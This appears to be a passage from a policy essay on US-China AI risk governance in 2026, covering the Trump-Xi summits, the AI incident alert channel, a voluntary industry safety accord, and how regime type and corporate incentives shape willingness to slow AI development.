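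Local officials hid the epidemics, which none of China's leaders had wanted. The famine, by contrast, came from the Great Leap, Mao's own project. The bad news did reach him, but nobody could make him act on it. This is only one case, but it suggests that personal rule adds most to the danger when the ruler is committed to whatever is going wrong. An AI programme on which a ruler had staked his reputation would be more like the Great Leap than like SARS.

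### China's AI safety institutions

Chinese institutions have paid more attention to AI safety since Drexel and Kelley wrote in 2023. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) wrote that by August 2024 the subject had risen among Beijing's priorities, although competition with other countries still affected how officials treated it. In 2025, several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a coalition that advises the government and represents China abroad. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They appear to have the government's support, but it is unclear how much influence they have.

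China can also make rules faster than most democracies. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text and images, in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law. If Chinese leaders decided a type of AI system was too dangerous, they could probably block its release within weeks.

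Drexel and Kelley anticipated some of this, objecting that much of Beijing's AI legislation exists to keep companies obedient and to suppress information that threatens the regime. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, published by the newsletter writer Joe Webster, Kelley wondered whether China's support for international standards was only for show. Kelley also pointed out that China had detained or harassed people who warned about earlier health crises.

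Chinese scientists' warnings about AI are probably not all for show. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that many of them are speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not publicized abroad. Its author accepts that some experts may speak up mainly to look farsighted. Foreigners can also raise the subject in China. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling there in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control with Chinese counterparts.

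This evidence weakens the claim that nobody in China can warn about AI, but it concerns AI in general. An official takes a much greater personal risk by reporting that a particular system, built by a favoured company to meet a deadline set from above, has failed its safety tests. Speeches and advisory bodies are little evidence of whether such a report would reach senior officials, and SARS and the death ceilings suggest that it might not.

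Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017. Leaders have tended to tighten control when they judged the economy and China's technological position to be strong, and to loosen it when they felt behind. In a close race, a government that can impose safety rules quickly could therefore remove them just as easily.

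## What today's leaders say and do about AI risk

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Companies in their countries build the most capable AI systems, so it matters whether each man thinks an accident could harm them both.

### The Washington summit

Ten days before the Washington talks, neither government wanted to slow AI development. On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate about AI danger as "fear-mongering".

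By the day of the talks, 24 September, the two leaders sounded further apart. Trump posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had called fears of AI a hoax earlier in the month, and had just told the United Nations that the US would reject any global mechanism to control it. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

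Xi's remarks may not be about AI accidents. In China's official summary of the private talks, he proposed preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which refers to people using it to do harm. "Human control" could refer to preventing a runaway system, but it could also mean requiring an officer to approve each missile launch. According to the same summary, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it. He may have been more worried in private than in public, or Chinese officials may have chosen his most agreeable sentence.

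The main practical result was a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested it to Chinese officials in Manhattan four days before the talks and left chip exports out of the discussion. Both governments confirmed the plan on 26 September, along with a separate dialogue on AI in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that there was still no formal AI agreement.

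An alert channel could help after an accident that governments survive. In RAND's Los Angeles exercise, for example, an early message from Beijing might have stopped Washington from retaliating against the wrong culprit. But the country sending the alert would have to admit a failure to its main rival, and its officials would first have to report that failure to their superiors. By mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

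### What they agreed in Shenzhen

Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This comparison may be the most useful item on the agenda, because an agreed test could serve as a known threshold like the one that helped Barrett and Dannenberg's students cooperate. But the policy analyst Paul Triolo told Forlini in September that the two countries had not yet agreed on which models to test or how to test them.

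After the meeting, Bessent announced a different result. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would lower the risk of a machine starting a war by mistake, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone builds more capable systems. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

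Some reports, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), give the impression of a broader deal on safety. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The narrower version is therefore more likely to be right.

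Neither leader's other actions that week suggest he was preparing to slow down. A rule tightening China's access to American AI chips took effect on the day they met (AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and he would not allow regulation to stifle it. Xi urged the same audience to use more AI in industry and called it an engine of growth (Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)).

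Trump also told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An arrangement that depends on two men getting along could end when either leaves office.

### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, five days after the Washington talks, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026) counts six companies in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia attended the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

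The companies promised four layers of control over their most advanced models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and supervision by their boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary but may lead to legislation. For now it creates no legal obligations (Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that ignored it might be embarrassed but would face no other penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, and in Gan's model it leaves the race as fast as before.

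The audits could still help, because an outside auditor has less reason than an employee to keep quiet about a failed safety test. But a company in a close race may release the system anyway, and the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop it.

### Warnings from people with something to gain

Much of the American pressure for limits comes from the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the United States and China to agree on a speed limit.

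Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law requiring the leading American laboratories to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

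Trump's adviser David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, such as rules that impose costs only the largest companies can afford. Brosi Babic, a professor in Hong Kong, had made much the same complaint about the September letter, telling Forlini that it was an attempt to hang on to "a vanishing market lead".

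The charge is partly plausible. Resident evaluators would be a much heavier burden for a small company than for Anthropic, and Amodei also wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Even if Anthropic would profit from these rules, it could still be right about the danger.

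The American experts in this dispute are speaking openly. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in September, and another publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10% (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). The president evidently heard that people were worried, since he called their fears a hoax. Even when advice isn't silenced, leaders can ignore it because they distrust the people giving it, and this can happen in a democracy as easily as in a dictatorship. AI warnings are especially easy to distrust because many of the people who know the systems best also make money from them.

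### What the public and researchers believe

Polls suggest that many Americans are uneasy about AI. The table combines figures collected in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with answers to two questions from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Who answered | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US public, 2023 | Are you concerned that AI could cause human extinction? | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
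| US public, 2023 | Do you support a six-month pause on training the most powerful models? | About 60% in favour |
| US public, 2025 | Should superintelligence wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable? | 64% agreed |
| AI researchers, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | How likely is this to happen because humans cannot control AI? | Median 10% |

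The 64% figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and employs two of the paper's authors. They report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the figure. All these results also predate the warnings and summits of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

The researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high as a different group gave for all causes. Mentioning a specific danger probably made it easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster.

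That difference is large enough to change a decision. In the earlier example, racing is worth −5.5 at a 10% risk of killing everyone and −0.25 at a 5% risk, so a leader who accepted the lower median would expect only a small net loss from racing.

### The opposite of what war research suggests

If the war findings applied directly to AI, the elected president, whom voters can punish, should be more cautious than the autocrat. In public, though, the president resisted limits and the autocrat asked for safeguards.

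Xi's calls for human control are weak evidence that he fears AI, though, because a leader who only wanted to look responsible while his engineers worked as fast as they could would make them too. Ordering Chinese companies to delay a model that was ready for release would be stronger evidence, because only a frightened leader would do that. Trump's words may also be a poor guide to his policy, because his Treasury Secretary proposed the incident channel. The two governments' actions on AI accidents are much more alike than their leaders' words. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and neither has promised to slow down.

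Another explanation is that China is behind and would gain from American restraint. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. But whether China would gain depends on the kind of restraint. Suppose China is six months behind the United States. If both countries halve their speed, China will need a year to reach the present American level, and the American lead in capability will stay the same. If both stop at an agreed ceiling, China can catch up completely. A rule that binds only American companies would also help China catch up.

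Beijing can ask for safeguards and still dislike the idea of a slowdown, perhaps because a slowdown might keep China in second place and safeguards against misuse would not. According to Forlini, people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. Fear of the rival can therefore explain both governments' positions without reference to who can remove their leaders. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

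Two leaders are also far too few to test a theory about types of government, and this pair is even less informative because US AI policy recently changed with the president. In 2023, Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful models. In November 2024, he and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The United States was a democracy throughout, so its type of government cannot explain the change, which probably reflects the beliefs of the president and the people around him.

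Even the contrast in accountability is weaker than it looks. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so voters can punish his party but cannot vote him out. Congress could remove him, but only with a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### Which kind of dictatorship is China?

Weeks's 2012 article classified China as a "machine", a civilian regime whose insiders can restrain the leader. Xi took power that year, so the label describes his predecessors.

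Many scholars now think China has changed regime type. The political scientist Susan Shirk wrote in 2018 of a return to "personalistic rule". That year, China abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. In 2022, Xi began a third term as party leader and filled the top committee with allies. In 2025, the party expelled several of its most senior generals, including some Xi had promoted.

These facts suggest the answer is "yes" to some of Weeks's eight questions, such as whether high office depends on the leader's favour and whether the leader controls the security forces. It is harder to tell whether the ruling committee is a rubber stamp, because outsiders cannot hear its debates. Specialists also disagree about how well the party shared power before Xi. Joseph Fewsmith argues in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021) that its rules for doing so were already weak. If so, Xi may have changed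 the system less than the new label implies.

In each of Kim's three comparisons, unrestrained civilian bosses have about twice the odds of starting a dispute that machines have, so reclassifying China from a machine to a boss roughly doubles its predicted odds.

People may also be tempted to classify Xi's rule according to how China handles AI. Someone who sees Xi calling for safeguards could say party officials still restrain him. If China later caused an accident through haste, the same person could say Xi had been a personalist dictator all along. A fair test would require scholars to classify China before looking at what it does about AI.

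### Decisions that presidents do not make

A theory about heads of state covers only some of the decisions that could lead to an accident. A president can restrict chip exports, order safety tests or decline to do either. But companies decide how long to test a model, when to release it and how much computing power to use for safety.

In September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back his company's development. Altman wrote that competitive pressure should never justify "recklessness". Both slowed down under a president who opposed doing so. Companies can also push a race forward by themselves. In 2025, Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

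Weeks's question about who can remove the leader is worth asking about companies too. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its board cannot easily restrain him, and the board supervision that Meta promised in the White House accord may mean little. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Employees can also be a domestic audience, and at OpenAI they protected the leader. The July letter shows that employees sometimes want more caution.

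A company can also escape part of the punishment for an accident, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, far more than the gain. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 billion, and it expects to profit from the early release. Like a secure dictator, it has good reason to risk an accident that would at worst bankrupt it, though limited liability would not protect its executives from an accident that killed everyone.

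### What voters can punish before a disaster

Even voters who want caution have trouble rewarding it. Suppose they think a president is equally likely to be reckless, with a 10% risk of an AI accident each term, or careful, with a 1% risk. After a term without an accident, they should lower their estimate of the chance that the president is reckless from 50% to only 48%, because most reckless presidents also get through a term safely. After an accident, they should raise it to 91%, but voting the president out would not undo the harm, and a bad enough accident would prevent the election.

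The downsides of caution are visible immediately. If a rival country releases a better model or a company moves its investment elsewhere, an opponent can blame the president who slowed AI development. Even people who know nothing about the technology can easily understand Trump's line that "whoever wins with AI wins."

AI was a newly prominent issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Trump's Republicans lost both houses of Congress. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, all of which voters can already see. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local contests. It also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would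 still have to sign it.

Officials in Beijing also struggle to judge a risk that has not yet caused harm. They can see whether China is catching up with the United States, but not whether Xi has avoided a disaster. Anyone who wanted to punish him for taking too much risk would have to persuade colleagues who owe him their jobs, with only a disputed forecast as evidence.
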